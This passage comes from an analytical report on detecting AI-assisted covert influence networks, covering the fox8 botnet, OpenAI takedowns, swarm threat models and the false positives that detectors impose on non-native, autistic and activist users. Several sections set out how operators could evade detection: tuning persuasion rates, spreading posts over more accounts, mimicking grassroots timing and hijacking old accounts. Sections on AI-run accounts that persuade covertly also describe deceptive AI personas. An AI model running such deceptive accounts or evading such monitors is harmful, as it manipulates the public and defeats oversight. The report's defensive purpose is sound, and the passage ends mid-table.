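Rybar, a pro-Russian military channel, had the highest similarity of the Telegram channels on most of the six events but the lowest combined score on all of them. It writes in Russian, so it shares almost no phrases with the English-language channels, and Russian word endings inflate the vocabulary measure. Antonakaki and Ioannidis take this as evidence that no single measure is enough. It is just as much a reason to doubt the combined score, which would probably rise if Rybar published the same posts in English. The study had no list of coordinated channels to check against, so nobody can tell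 whether Rybar should rank last.

News coverage is another problem, because outlets reporting on the same event would use the same words at the same time without coordinating. The phrase "president donald trump" was the first or second most widely shared across the channels during both main events, and the average Telegram score was highest for the diplomacy between Donald Trump and Ukraine.

### What an operator could change

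Much of the skill signal disappeared in the community-aligned condition. Its success rate of 9% was three times the human average, but 11% of active users and a quarter of experts did better. Matching the community's style halved the success rate in this experiment. A result from one fine-tuned model doesn't establish that this drop is unavoidable, and a later model might match the style while persuading more people.

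An operator could also accept a lower success rate, such as 6%. The accounts would still persuade twice as often as the average person, but the test above would catch only one in 20 of them. Or the operator could keep the rate at 17% and divide the comments among three times as many accounts. With only 15 comments per account, the test would need a threshold of four deltas to keep false alarms below 0.2%, and it would then catch about 24% of the accounts instead of 80%. The extra accounts would create more work for the operator and give Reddit more chances to notice suspicious logins.

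More capable models could make unusual persuasive skill a stronger signal, if operators use the models' full persuasive ability. But ordinary users have the same models. If many of them use chatbots to improve their arguments, the human success rate will rise, and the 3% measured around the time of the experiment will become a poor baseline.

A more basic limit of the delta count is that few other sites record when someone changes their mind. On X or Telegram, an analyst would have to use likes, shares or replies instead, which posts also get for being funny, provoking outrage or coming from someone famous.

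### Skilled and formulaic people

A test that flags accounts for unusual persuasive skill is most likely to wrongly flag the people the forum depends on. About one in 28 experts outperformed the average generic AI comment. A lawyer who answers only legal questions might do so too, as might someone who replies only to posters who already seem to be wavering.

A test based on rhetoric would flag a real domestic violence shelter worker who mentions her job in most comments, cites research and disagrees with the poster each time, because Jaidka and Ahmed found the same pattern in the AI accounts. A test for shared style would also flag debaters trained to use the same structure, specialists with a common vocabulary, and non-native speakers with similar schooling.

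Some of these people could clear themselves through their posting history. An expert who was earning deltas at the same rate in 2019 did not need a language model to do it. Talented newcomers can't clear themselves this way because they have no earlier record.

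## AI-assisted networks caught in operation

The Zurich accounts became public because the researchers who ran them came forward. Other operators don't, so investigators need a first lead. In several cases the operators supplied it themselves, for example by letting a bot post ChatGPT's refusals or by asking ChatGPT to write up their work for a superior. Patterns across accounts usually mattered more later, when investigators had to work out how far a network extended.

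### The botnet that posted ChatGPT's refusals

Early versions of ChatGPT often refused requests with a sentence containing "as an AI language model". An operator who sends the chatbot's output straight to Twitter will sometimes publish a refusal by accident. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, Yang and Menczer (2023) searched for the phrase in tweets from October 2022 to April 2023 and found it in 12,226 tweets by 9,112 accounts.

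Even this phrase was weak evidence that a bot ran the account. Yang and Menczer judged that 76 of 100 sampled accounts probably belonged to people sharing ChatGPT's output. They noticed that some of the likely bots in the sample kept linking to the same three obscure websites, including fox8.news. They found 1,140 accounts that linked to at least one of these sites and named the network fox8.

Other evidence supported the link. The three websites shared an IP address and were registered within two days of each other in February 2023. Each bot followed about 13 of the others on average, with much less variation than real users show. Per pair of accounts, the bots replied to one another about 12 times as often as the other accounts in the search did. Many of the bots posted stolen selfies.

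The figure of 1,140 is probably too low. The search returned 9,112 accounts, which is exactly the sum of the 1,140 bots and the 7,972 accounts outside the botnet. Every bot that Yang and Menczer counted had therefore posted the phrase, and their count leaves out any bot in the network that never posted it.

They then tested whether existing tools could have found the bots without the refusals. Botometer, which scores a Twitter account on more than 1,000 features, rated nearly all of them as human. GPTZero gave all the tweets scores close to zero, even those in which ChatGPT identified itself as an AI. OpenAI's text classifier at the time gave the refusals high scores, but its scores for the bots' other tweets ranged from very low to very high.

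Averaging the OpenAI classifier's scores over each account's tweets looked more promising on equal numbers of bots and humans, with an F1 of 0.84, but it appeared to produce many false positives on randomly chosen accounts. Yang and Menczer applied the same threshold to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, and it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring accounts by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Many of the others had posted just one or two very short tweets, and the classifier scored both "thank you" and "amen" above the threshold.

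If 1% of those random accounts were AI-run and the method caught all of them, its precision would be only about 2.5%. Trokhymovych and colleagues later got an AUC of 0.989 on the same bots, but that result needs similar caution because their human accounts weren't a random sample of Twitter either.

A group-level pattern could in principle have exposed fox8 without the refusals. About 3% of the bots' tweets, or four or five per account, linked to the three websites, which is enough to show up in a graph of shared links. But the pattern was much easier to see once the refusals had drawn attention to these accounts.

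### Coordinated accounts before the 2024 US election

In *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, Cinus and three colleagues (2024) started from group patterns. They collected posts about the US presidential election from May and June 2024, including 6 million from X, 4.3 million from Telegram and 46,310 from Facebook. They linked accounts that shared unusually similar sets of web addresses and, separately, accounts on the same platform whose posts on the same day were nearly identical in meaning.

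For the web addresses, the researchers used two thresholds, one for the strength of the connection between two accounts and one for an account's centrality in the graph. They raised both until the density of the least dense remaining cluster rose sharply. For meaning, they used fixed thresholds from earlier research. Together, the two methods identified 233 Telegram channels, 764 X accounts and 25 Facebook pages or groups, with almost no overlap between the accounts each method found.

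A RoBERTa classifier then estimated how much of the accounts' text was AI-generated. The coordinated accounts used more AI text than organic ones on Telegram, about the same amount on X, and less on Facebook. If Facebook had treated AI text as a sign of coordination, it would therefore have suspected organic accounts more than coordinated ones.

All 16 of the Facebook accounts that posted similar text belonged to The Young Turks, a left-leaning American media network, and they made up most of the 25 coordinated accounts. The Facebook comparison was therefore largely between one media company and everyone else, so it provides little evidence about how covert campaigns use AI.

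The Telegram result is more interesting but also uncertain. The classifier had a precision of 0.87 to 0.97 on test data from the various platforms, but precision falls when AI text is rarer. With the same error rates, a precision of 0.90 on a sample that is half machine-written would fall to about 0.16 where machines write 2% of posts. Cinus and colleagues found that AI text was fairly rare, so part of the gap on Telegram could come from the detector making more mistakes on the coordinated channels' style.

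No one outside the project confirmed that these accounts were deceptive. The strongest case is on Telegram, where coordinated accounts made up about 1% of the channels but posted nearly half of the links to Russian state-affiliated media. None of those accounts was linked to a media organisation. But on X, one cluster of 19 accounts had shared 880 links to Fox News, which enthusiastic viewers might also do. The project could use the graph to find accounts that behaved alike, but would have needed private records to establish who ran them.

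### What an AI company can see

An AI company can read logs of what an operator asks its model to do. It can use these logs to find plans that never appear in a post and to check whether its model wrote a text, without having to guess from the style.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a case that began with AI-generated social media posts. The operators prompted ChatGPT in Russian and told it to remove clues to their nationality. Most of the posts promoted the International Burke Institute, which presented itself as a community of experts based in Israel and published a "sovereignty index" favourable to Russia.

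The posts led OpenAI to the institute's website. OpenAI's models had not written the articles there, but OpenAI checked 36 of them and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong author's name. A perfect single-post detector would have classified the copied articles as human writing and missed the deception. Another clue was a clumsy translation in an article that called Germany's "traffic-light" coalition "the Svetofor coalition", after the Russian word for a traffic light.

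Outsiders could check part of this case. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*, the website listed at least three of the council's current and former experts, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found another listed author who hadn't known the site was using her name. The institute insists it is a legitimate think tank. OpenAI could not determine how the operators in Russia were connected to the few real people in Israel who seem to have represented the institute.

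In October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described two more campaigns. Operators in the first, "Dark Clark", worked from Russia and targeted Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They appeared to control the Social Research Center through a fake persona, Mia Clark. The center recruited local researchers who apparently did not know they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Much of what it published was the researchers' own work.

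Neither kind of public detection would have worked well against the center. A single-post detector would have found human writing, and a coordination graph would have found a research organisation's staff sharing its work. The operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports describing the campaign to their superiors. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, said in NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) that this shortcut "helped get them caught".

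Such reports are better evidence of what operators did than of what they achieved, because people who report to a boss have a reason to exaggerate. The Russians claimed to have impersonated a regional education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, and it drew a response from a Polish member of the European Parliament. But Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) notes that the operators also took credit for events they had nothing to do with.

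In the second campaign, "Bogus Bylines", operators in Iran used seven fake journalists to place almost 100 articles about the US-Iran conflict. The articles appeared between July 2025 and October 2026. Commercial detectors work best on long English texts like these. However, the operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles, as many honest writers do. An editor could have learned from a high score that AI had helped with the text, but not that the author didn't exist, so requesting a video call to verify the author's identity might have been more useful.

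The same operators also generated batches of social media comments, which a group-level method would have had a better chance of catching. The comments attracted little attention, while one of the outlets that ran the articles had nearly 2 million Facebook followers. OpenAI has found that, across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, those that got material into real media tended to reach more people than those that relied on fake accounts. Searching only for clusters of accounts could therefore miss the more effective campaigns.

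Logs are most convincing when other evidence corroborates them. The operators of a campaign that OpenAI named "Sneer Review" used ChatGPT to write a performance review describing how they had set up and run the campaign. According to GBH's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025), the network's behaviour on social media closely matched that description.

Most requests to an AI model don't clearly reveal the user's purpose. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI describes a "gray zone" that includes translating a text, changing code or building a website, any of which could serve an honest business or a covert campaign. A list of confirmed cases doesn't show how many innocent users investigators looked at first. An operator can also avoid an AI company's logs by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on their own computers.

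### A bot farm and 200,000 accounts

In July 2024, the US Justice Department (2024) announced that it had searched 968 accounts on X and seized two internet domains. It attributed the accounts to a bot farm that the state-run network RT developed and Russia's Federal Security Service operated. The operators used AI to create fictitious profiles, many of which posed as Americans.

The announcement doesn't explain how investigators first found the network, so it's unclear whether an outside analyst would have spotted the accounts. X suspended "the remaining" accounts identified in the court documents, which suggests that it had not already caught them all. A single-post detector might not have helped, since the operator of an account with an AI-written profile can write or copy every post. The US, Canadian and Dutch agencies also published details of the bot farm's software. Traces of shared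 software could help platforms find other accounts even if their posts are entirely different.

X's disclosure of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts in August 2026 gave outsiders less information. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that the 200 accounts posting about AI and energy complained about strain on the power grid and shared cartoons of data-centre operators getting rich at the public's expense. According to Engadget's *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm*, the people running the accounts probably made images with ChatGPT.

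DiResta points out in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* that X did not explain what the other 199,800 accounts did or how much engagement the 200 received. The 200 might have been a dedicated campaign against data centres, or data centres might have been one of many subjects in a large spam operation. Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found that it had practically no audience.

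OpenAI had apparently come across part of the same network nearly three months earlier. Its report *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that the company had banned. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) adds that the operators asked for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They also had ChatGPT polish work reports that revealed how they tried to avoid detection. Combining X's records of how the network's accounts behaved on X with OpenAI's records of what the operators asked for would have given a fuller picture than either company had.

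### Logins, devices and payments

Platforms hold records that identify a network more directly than its posts do. Suppose the 50 water-plant accounts never share a link or post at the same time, but 41 of them have logged in from the same four phones. Those 41 accounts would almost certainly have the same operator, even if the mother, the plumber and the school nurse among them write differently.

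Each kind of record can have an ordinary explanation. Thousands of students or mobile customers can share an IP address, and a VPN, a service that routes traffic through another computer, can make a user in Moscow appear to be in Madrid. A shared phone is stronger evidence, but families share phones, and a marketing agency may openly run dozens of clients' accounts from one office. Payments can link accounts that use different phones and connections, for example when the same card is charged for all their advertisements or several chatbot subscriptions. But an operator can pay through middlemen, and many fake accounts never buy anything. Investigators therefore look for several of these links at once.

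These records are better evidence of how accounts are connected than of who ordered the work. DiResta notes that technical signals might convince Twitter that a network operated from China without showing whether the Chinese government directed it. The operators could also be contractors, who run campaigns for both governments and private clients.

Outsiders rarely see any of this evidence, because login and payment records contain private information about real people and publishing the exact signals would help operators avoid them. As a partial substitute, platforms used to give researchers the posts from accounts they had removed. The Stanford Internet Observatory, where DiResta worked, published more than 70 analyses of takedowns and coordinated operations between 2019 and 2024. The evidence supported the platform's description in only some cases.

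One of those analyses shows why the posts matter even without the private records. In October 2022, Twitter released data on six networks that had targeted the US midterm elections. The networks had posted 705,864 tweets, 84% of which received no likes. Reporting only the number of accounts or tweets would have made the networks seem far more successful than they were.

DiResta has an obvious interest in this argument, because political pressure led to the closure of the observatory. But X and OpenAI have an interest too. Both belong to an industry that needs new data centres, and a foreign campaign against data centres makes it easier for that industry to dismiss real opponents. Outsiders with access to the posts could check how large and influential such a campaign was, though they might still have to trust the company about the logins.

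### Only the caught networks are known

The cases differ in how much anyone can learn about how the networks were discovered. In the table, "public group pattern" means evidence that an outside analyst could have found without a company's private records.

| Network | First lead | Would a single-post detector have been enough? | Would a public group pattern have been enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| fox8 | Refusals posted by accident | No | Yes, in principle |
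| 2024 election clusters | Shared links and similar posts | No | To find them, but not to prove deception |
| Russian bot farm | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |
| Burke Institute | AI-generated posts | Only as a starting point | To link the promotional accounts, but not to find the operators |
| Dark Clark | Use of ChatGPT, mainly for internal reports | No | Probably not |
| Bogus Bylines | Use of ChatGPT for articles and pitches | No | Probably not for the articles |
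| X's 200,000 accounts | Not disclosed | Unknown | Unknown |

This list probably overrepresents careless operators, because they are easier to catch. Suppose 50 careless and 50 careful networks are active, and defenders catch 60% of the careless ones and 4% of the careful ones. They will catch 30 careless networks and two careful ones. Anyone who generalised from those 32 networks would think that 94% of operators were careless, and a classifier trained on them would learn mostly to recognise careless operators. Yang and Menczer make the same point when they call fox8 "likely the tip of the iceberg".

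Comparing two defenders' catches doesn't fully solve the problem. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times:

estimated total = (caught by A × caught by B) / caught by both

If two companies each caught 32 of the 100 networks at the rates above and made their mistakes independently, they would have about 18 networks in common, and the formula would estimate a total of about 57. That estimate is 43 too low because both companies tend to catch the same careless operators, so estimates like this are closer to a minimum than to the true total.

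DiResta reports that the Stanford group found dozens of accounts still active on X after Meta had identified them, including 81 linked to China. Either Meta's findings had not been shared with X, or X had not acted on them.

Which networks are caught also depends on who is looking. OpenAI finds operators who use its models, Meta finds those on its platforms, and academic researchers find patterns visible in public data. Meta's judgement that behavioural detection remains effective is likewise based on the networks it has found on its platforms.

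### Continuous detection and the problem of imitation

Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, worry about more capable networks than most of those above. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content. The agents also adapt to people's reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work on several platforms. Such a swarm could avoid the copied wording and synchronised posting that exposed earlier botnets.

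Schroeder and colleagues, who include Menczer, propose "always-on detection with public audits" as the first line of defence. Platforms would continuously scan live traffic for coordination that is too unlikely to be chance, and outsiders would audit how well this worked. Like Facebook's policy on inauthentic behaviour, the scans would assess accounts by their behaviour, regardless of what they post. Schroeder and colleagues want the scans to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, but don't expect to stop every swarm.

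Continuous scanning makes the false-positive problem harder, because the platform repeats its test all day. If the platform checks 10,000 topics every hour and the test raises a false alarm once in 10,000 checks, there will be about 24 false alarms a day. Calculating the false-alarm rate would require a reliable null model, which researchers still lack.

Auditors could estimate precision by checking a random sample of the flagged groups against the private records. They could also plant harmless test campaigns and count how many the platform caught. Schroeder and colleagues suggest secure environments in which approved researchers can analyse platform data, and they want companies to disclose when they flag an account for coordinated inauthentic behaviour.

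They doubt that platforms would do all this voluntarily, since fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures that bring in advertising money. They propose enforcing the rules through advertising markets and app stores, which could exclude platforms that don't comply. But they warn that a government could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

Most seriously, Schroeder and colleagues expect attackers to train swarms to copy the statistical patterns of grassroots movements. Real protests often begin with a burst of similar posts from people who have never coordinated before. An operator could study a real campaign against a water plant and reproduce how many people joined each hour, how often they repeated one another and how quickly they lost interest. A detector relying on those measures would then flag both campaigns or neither, because they would look the same.

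Logins, devices and post histories might still distinguish 10,000 protesters from an operator's accounts, because the protesters have thousands of different phones and many years of unrelated posts. An operator could hijack old accounts or rent access to other people's devices, but that costs money and creates more ways to get caught.

Schroeder and colleagues also recommend testing detectors on simulated swarms, which they think may be the only reliable way to see how swarms behave. But the *TeleTwin* simulation showed that the results can be misleading if the simulated organic accounts are unrealistic.

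None of the takedowns above provides clear evidence of a fully autonomous swarm operating at scale. In October 2026, OpenAI concluded that Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier. The New York Times investigation into groups that used AI agents for every stage of a campaign comes closer to such evidence, but it doesn't show that the agents worked without human direction. X has published too little about the 200,000 accounts to determine whether they were run autonomously.

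The absence of a confirmed swarm is only moderate evidence that none exists, because a well-run swarm would be among the hardest networks to catch. It is stronger evidence against very large swarms than small ones. Ten careful accounts could easily go unnoticed, but an operator with 10,000 would have to get them all past a platform's registration checks and keep them running without leaving a common trace in the platform's records.

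## What false positives cost ordinary users

Careful operators leave weak traces, so a platform that wants to catch them has to act on weaker evidence and will act against some innocent people. Single-post detectors mostly flag individuals whose writing resembles a model's, while group-level methods can wrongly flag a whole group of people at once because they act alike, such as activists, fans or readers of the same newspaper.

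### Many scattered errors or one large one

Suppose a platform has a million innocent users who each publish 20 posts a month, and its single-post detector wrongly flags 0.1% of posts. Each user has about a 2% chance (1 − 0.999²⁰) of being flagged at least once in a month, so the detector would flag roughly 20,000 of them. Over a year, the chance rises to about 21%.

Those figures assume that every user is equally likely to be wrongly flagged. Suppose half of the wrong flags fall on 1% of users because of how they write. The detector then flags about 5% of those users' posts. As a precaution, a platform might act only on accounts with three flags in a month. That rule would wrongly catch about one person in the million each month if errors were spread evenly, but about 750 if they were concentrated this way, almost all of them from the same 10,000 users.

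A group-level method may flag far fewer people. If its only mistake that month is to treat a community of 500 as a campaign, it flags one-fortieth as many people as the detector did. But a platform that acts on the mistake removes all 500 together, including the friends who could have vouched for one another. The members may also share political views. If they are among 2,000 real users who oppose the water plant, the mistake removes a quarter of those opponents from the platform.

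Routine checks could easily miss such an error. A random sample of 1,000 users would include about 20 whom the detector had wrongly flagged, but it would have a 61% chance of including nobody from the community of 500.

### Non-native and other unusual writers

The best-known evidence of bias, now several years old, comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). Weixin Liang and colleagues ran seven detectors on 91 essays that Chinese students had written for TOEFL, an English proficiency test, and on 88 essays by American eighth-graders. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays and 5.1% of the American ones as AI-written. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and at least one flagged 89 of the 91, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Detectors Biased Against Non-Native English Writers*.

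The researchers blamed the false positives on the students' limited vocabulary, which makes a text easier for a language model to predict. When they had ChatGPT give the TOEFL essays more native-sounding words, the detectors flagged fewer of them, as Liang recounts in a later thesis. When they simplified the vocabulary of the American essays, the detectors flagged more of them.

Two sets of about 90 essays can't establish a general rate, and the writers differed in age and subject as well as language. Newer tests find smaller gaps. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested a current commercial detector, Plagramme, on the same essays and on Czech ones. Pangram compared its own detector with Turnitin's on texts of at least 300 words.

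| Detector and texts | Non-native writers wrongly flagged | Native writers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors in 2023, English essays (average) | 61.3% | 5.1% |
| Plagramme, the same English essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme, Czech essays | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Turnitin, longer English texts | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram, the same longer texts | 0.02% | 0.00% |

Al Ali and colleagues found no systematic bias in any of the three kinds of detector they tested on Czech. Learners' limited vocabulary makes their writing more predictable, but their grammatical mistakes make it less predictable, and Czech's many word endings give them more chances to make mistakes. On the English essays, Plagramme's scores were almost unrelated to predictability, so something else must explain the 23.1%.

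Pangram, the vendor, reports an overall false-positive rate of 0.032% for non-native English and 0.01% for text in general. If both rates held for short posts, a non-native speaker who posts 20 times a month would have a 0.6% chance of a false flag each month, compared with 0.2% for a typical user. But the gap may be wider for short posts. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) notes that Turnitin found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, and few social media posts are that long.

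The largest comparison of student groups, *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025), tested 16 publicly available detectors on 41,743 essays by American school students, about a quarter of them English learners. Most detectors flagged learners' essays more often, but the effect was usually small. Detectors that better separated human from machine text tended to be less biased, and the most accurate showed almost no gap.

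Seven of the detectors flagged non-White learners significantly more often than other students, while only one flagged White learners significantly more often. Sample size may explain part of this difference, because a gap of the same size is harder to confirm with the 1,221 essays by White learners than with the 9,443 by non-White learners.

Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of US teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for an assignment. Black teenagers reported this twice as often as white or Latino teenagers. Yet the detectors that Stowe and colleagues tested generally flagged Black students' essays less often than other students', so bias in the software doesn't fully explain who gets accused. Teachers' own suspicions may account for some of the extra accusations, though the survey and the detector tests covered different students.

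Chambers and Kelley's experiment used about 60,000 Reddit posts. A detector from 2019 flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% from comparable general forums. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically significant, but they identified autistic writers only by which forum a post came from, and a platform today would use a newer detector.

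Dialect and slang may matter more on social media. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on many kinds of writing. The best one, Desklib, had a precision of at least 0.97 on school essays, but 0.74 on posts in Standard American English, 0.44 on posts in Singaporean English and 0.38 on posts in African American English. The paper doesn't report false-positive rates, so the size of the risk to each group is unclear.

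The choice of detector can matter more than the writer's background. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on manuscripts that non-native researchers had sent to an editing company. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the detectors' false-positive rates ranged from 0% to 100%, though some of the worst results probably reflect poor default thresholds. Professional editing by humans raised the rate of one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, from 25.2% to 31.6% but lowered that of another, MAGE, from 16.7% to 7.6%. A writer who pays an editor can't know whether the changes will make a false accusation more or less likely.

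### People who use AI for help

A person might dictate a post because of a disability and have a chatbot tidy the transcript, or write in Portuguese and publish a machine translation. If a detector flags either post as machine-assisted, the flag is accurate, but the platform should not treat it as evidence of deception.

In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) measured how often commercial detectors flag edited text. They had Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of 642 abstracts from published papers. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013–2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 38%. For abstracts from 2023–2025, Pangram flagged 80% of the improved versions and GPTZero flagged 49%.

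The two detectors flagged no more than 4% of the AI-written versions after a commercial tool disguised them. Someone who asks an AI for help and leaves its wording alone is therefore much more likely to be flagged than someone who disguises it. This may not hold for every disguising tool, since Pangram performed far better against a different one in Jabarian and Imas's test. The edits were also fairly heavy, because the prompt asked for better, more human-sounding prose rather than corrected grammar.

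Lighter edits can also trigger flags. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) asked five models to make "extremely minor" changes to human texts. Pangram flagged 43% of the texts edited by Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and GPTZero flagged 65%. Across all 12 detectors, the average flag rate was about 45% for Llama 2 and 25–32% for the newer models, so people who rely on old free models may run a higher risk. But Llama 2 probably changed more than it was told to, since far more of its edits failed a check that they kept close to the original meaning.

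*AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* found a smaller effect with GPT-4o as the detector. GPT-4o wrongly flagged about 5% of human-written Arabic articles after another model had polished a tenth of the text.

Translation may be less risky than rewriting. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (Kirichenko, 2026) cites a Russian benchmark on which detection accuracy was 99% for freely generated text but 62% for machine translations. There is less evidence on disability. Basu and colleagues included essays by students with disabilities, but the students wrote them without AI, so the results don't apply to people who depend on AI tools.

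### Accounts wrongly counted as bots

Social scientists had the same problem earlier with Botometer, which scores how bot-like a Twitter account is. Many studies counted every account that scored above some threshold as a bot. In *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020) scored 4,134 verified bot and human accounts over three months. The scores were imprecise, especially for accounts in languages other than English. They also varied over time, so a study could count the same person as human in one month and as a bot in another.

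Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, inspected hundreds of accounts that published studies had counted as social bots and found no social bots among them. They defined a social bot as an automated account that someone runs to manipulate opinion, so a harmless automated account would not have counted.

Some later researchers checked the tool before relying on it. *The Botization of Science?* (2023) compared the tool's results with lists of known scholars and journals, and raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6 because that considerably reduced false positives. A higher threshold protects people with borderline scores, but those with high scores are still mistaken for bots. *Social Bots* (2023), a handbook chapter that uses Botometer as its case study, gives practical advice on detecting bots.

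### Communities that look coordinated

Many news sites have a share button that fills in the text of a post. Two strangers who use it without editing the text will publish identical posts. Pacheco, Flammini and Menczer (2020) warn about this source of false positives in *Unveiling Coordinated Groups Behind White Helmets Disinformation*, their study of a disinformation campaign against a Syrian rescue organisation. They linked Twitter accounts that posted similar text within ten seconds.

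To check the problem, they searched for the exact text that the *New York Times* button produced for one popular headline. They found eight tweets spread over more than 16 hours, no two in the same minute. Accounts that used an automation service posted three times as many tweets with their version of the headline within a single minute. For this story, a ten-second window was enough to tell readers from automated accounts.

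Pacheco and colleagues kept an account if it had at least two matches, but that rule might not protect ordinary readers who share a big story. If readers pressed the share button 600 times an hour, each reader's post would have, on average, more than three others within ten seconds of it, and about 85% of these readers would have at least two matches. Requiring two matches between the same pair of accounts would clear nearly all of them. That stricter rule shrank the researchers' network by 60%, but they caution that it could miss operators who alternate between accounts.

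They also looked for accounts that repeatedly retweeted someone within ten seconds. The most obvious result was a set of accounts that automatically retweeted news organisations, probably to gain followers. Nothing suggested that the organisations controlled these accounts. *TeleTwin*'s detectors made similar errors with channels that compile news.

Activists can look more coordinated than manipulators. In *The Spread of Propaganda by Coordinated Communities on Social Media* (2021), one of the most tightly coordinated communities consisted of protesters, and a method based on coordination alone would have labelled them malicious. Another community had the second-lowest coordination, but its more coordinated members spread more propaganda. The researchers treat that correlation as a sign of malicious intent, but it is weak evidence because sincere campaigners also repeat persuasive slogans.

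Politicians are at risk of being falsely flagged partly because staff may run their accounts and schedule posts in advance. Vargas and colleagues, whose classifier misclassified the US Congress as a coordinated campaign, point this out. Mannocci and colleagues describe coordination that arises without an organiser, when many people spontaneously converge on the same topic, as fans might when a singer releases a surprise album.

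### What happens after a flag

The clearest reports of harm to individuals come from education. Chambers and Kelley describe an autistic professor accused of writing emails with AI and an autistic student whose professor accused her of the same thing. Both thought their writing style might be the reason. Kirichenko argues that such an accusation does more harm than failing to detect a machine-written text, because people find it hard to prove that they wrote something themselves.

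Some people will respond by posting less or by changing how they write, but a change of style could help or backfire. The detectors of 2023 were more likely to flag simple vocabulary, while in the test by Karr and colleagues, Pangram and GPTZero gave higher scores to texts with more long words and academic terms. That correlation partly reflects the style of the model that rewrote the abstracts, so it doesn't prove that plainer writing would protect anyone.

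It is often hard to tell whether one of these methods caused a wrongful penalty on social media. In February 2022, just before Russia invaded Ukraine, Twitter suspended about a dozen accounts that tracked Russian troop movements. Some users suspected a coordinated reporting campaign, but Twitter attributed the suspensions to human error. The case illustrates the harm a mistake can do, but it can't be used to estimate the error rate of a coordination graph or a single-post detector.

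In July 2018, Facebook removed a network for coordinated inauthentic behaviour, along with the event page for a counter-protest in Washington. A fake page had created the event, but five legitimate pages were co-hosting it, and local activists objected that the protest was real. Facebook may have identified the network correctly and still harmed people outside it by removing the event page.

In February 2020, Twitter suspended about 70 accounts that had posted identical messages supporting Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign. The campaign was paying people to promote it, so the posts were coordinated, but many of the accounts belonged to real people. Twitter said some account holders could regain access by verifying that they controlled the accounts.

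Official figures are of limited use for measuring false positives. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish how many complaints they receive about moderation and how many decisions they reverse. These totals combine fake accounts with other violations, such as nudity and spam, as does Meta's estimate that about one in ten removals was a mistake. The complaint totals also leave out people who never complain. Suppose a platform suspends 1,000 accounts, 100 users complain and it correctly reinstates 30. Between 3% and 93% of the suspensions could have been wrong, depending on how many of the other 900 users were innocent.

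### Limits on detectors and reviewers

Jabarian and Imas suggest that an institution first set a cap on false positives, such as 0.5%, then adjust each detector's threshold to stay under the cap and compare how much AI text each one still catches. A cap that suits essays can be far too loose for posts. At 0.5% per post, about 9.5% of innocent users who post 20 times a month would get at least one flag each month, so a platform should set the cap per user. Jabarian and Imas also call for regular public audits, because detectors and language models keep changing.

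An audit needs enough text from each community to find the detector's errors. For example, ruling out a false-positive rate above 0.1% for Singaporean English takes about 3,000 posts without an error. For group-level methods, auditors should sample whole flagged groups and include fan clubs, protest movements and news aggregators among the innocent test cases. They should also repeat the audits, because *TeleTwin*'s errors shifted with the news.

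Requiring a second kind of evidence helps only if it is independent of the first. If 1% of innocent accounts show suspicious wording, 1% show suspicious timing, and the two are unrelated, only 0.01% will show both. But a protest makes people write similar things at the same time, so the combined rate among protesters could be close to 1%. Shared devices or a batch of new accounts would be better supporting evidence.

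Human review also depends on what the reviewer sees. Stowe and colleagues had three experts judge short texts, half of them written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The experts' accuracy ranged from 45% to 53%, no better than guessing. They showed no significant bias against any group, though three people are too few to rule it out. A reviewer who only rereads a flagged post may add very little. Account history and links to other accounts would be more useful, and Vargas and colleagues designed their classifier to give analysts this sort of evidence daily.

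### Penalties and appeals

The evidence a platform requires should rise with the harm a mistake would do. It could use a scale like this:

| Action | Cost to an innocent user | Reasonable minimum evidence |
|---|---|---|
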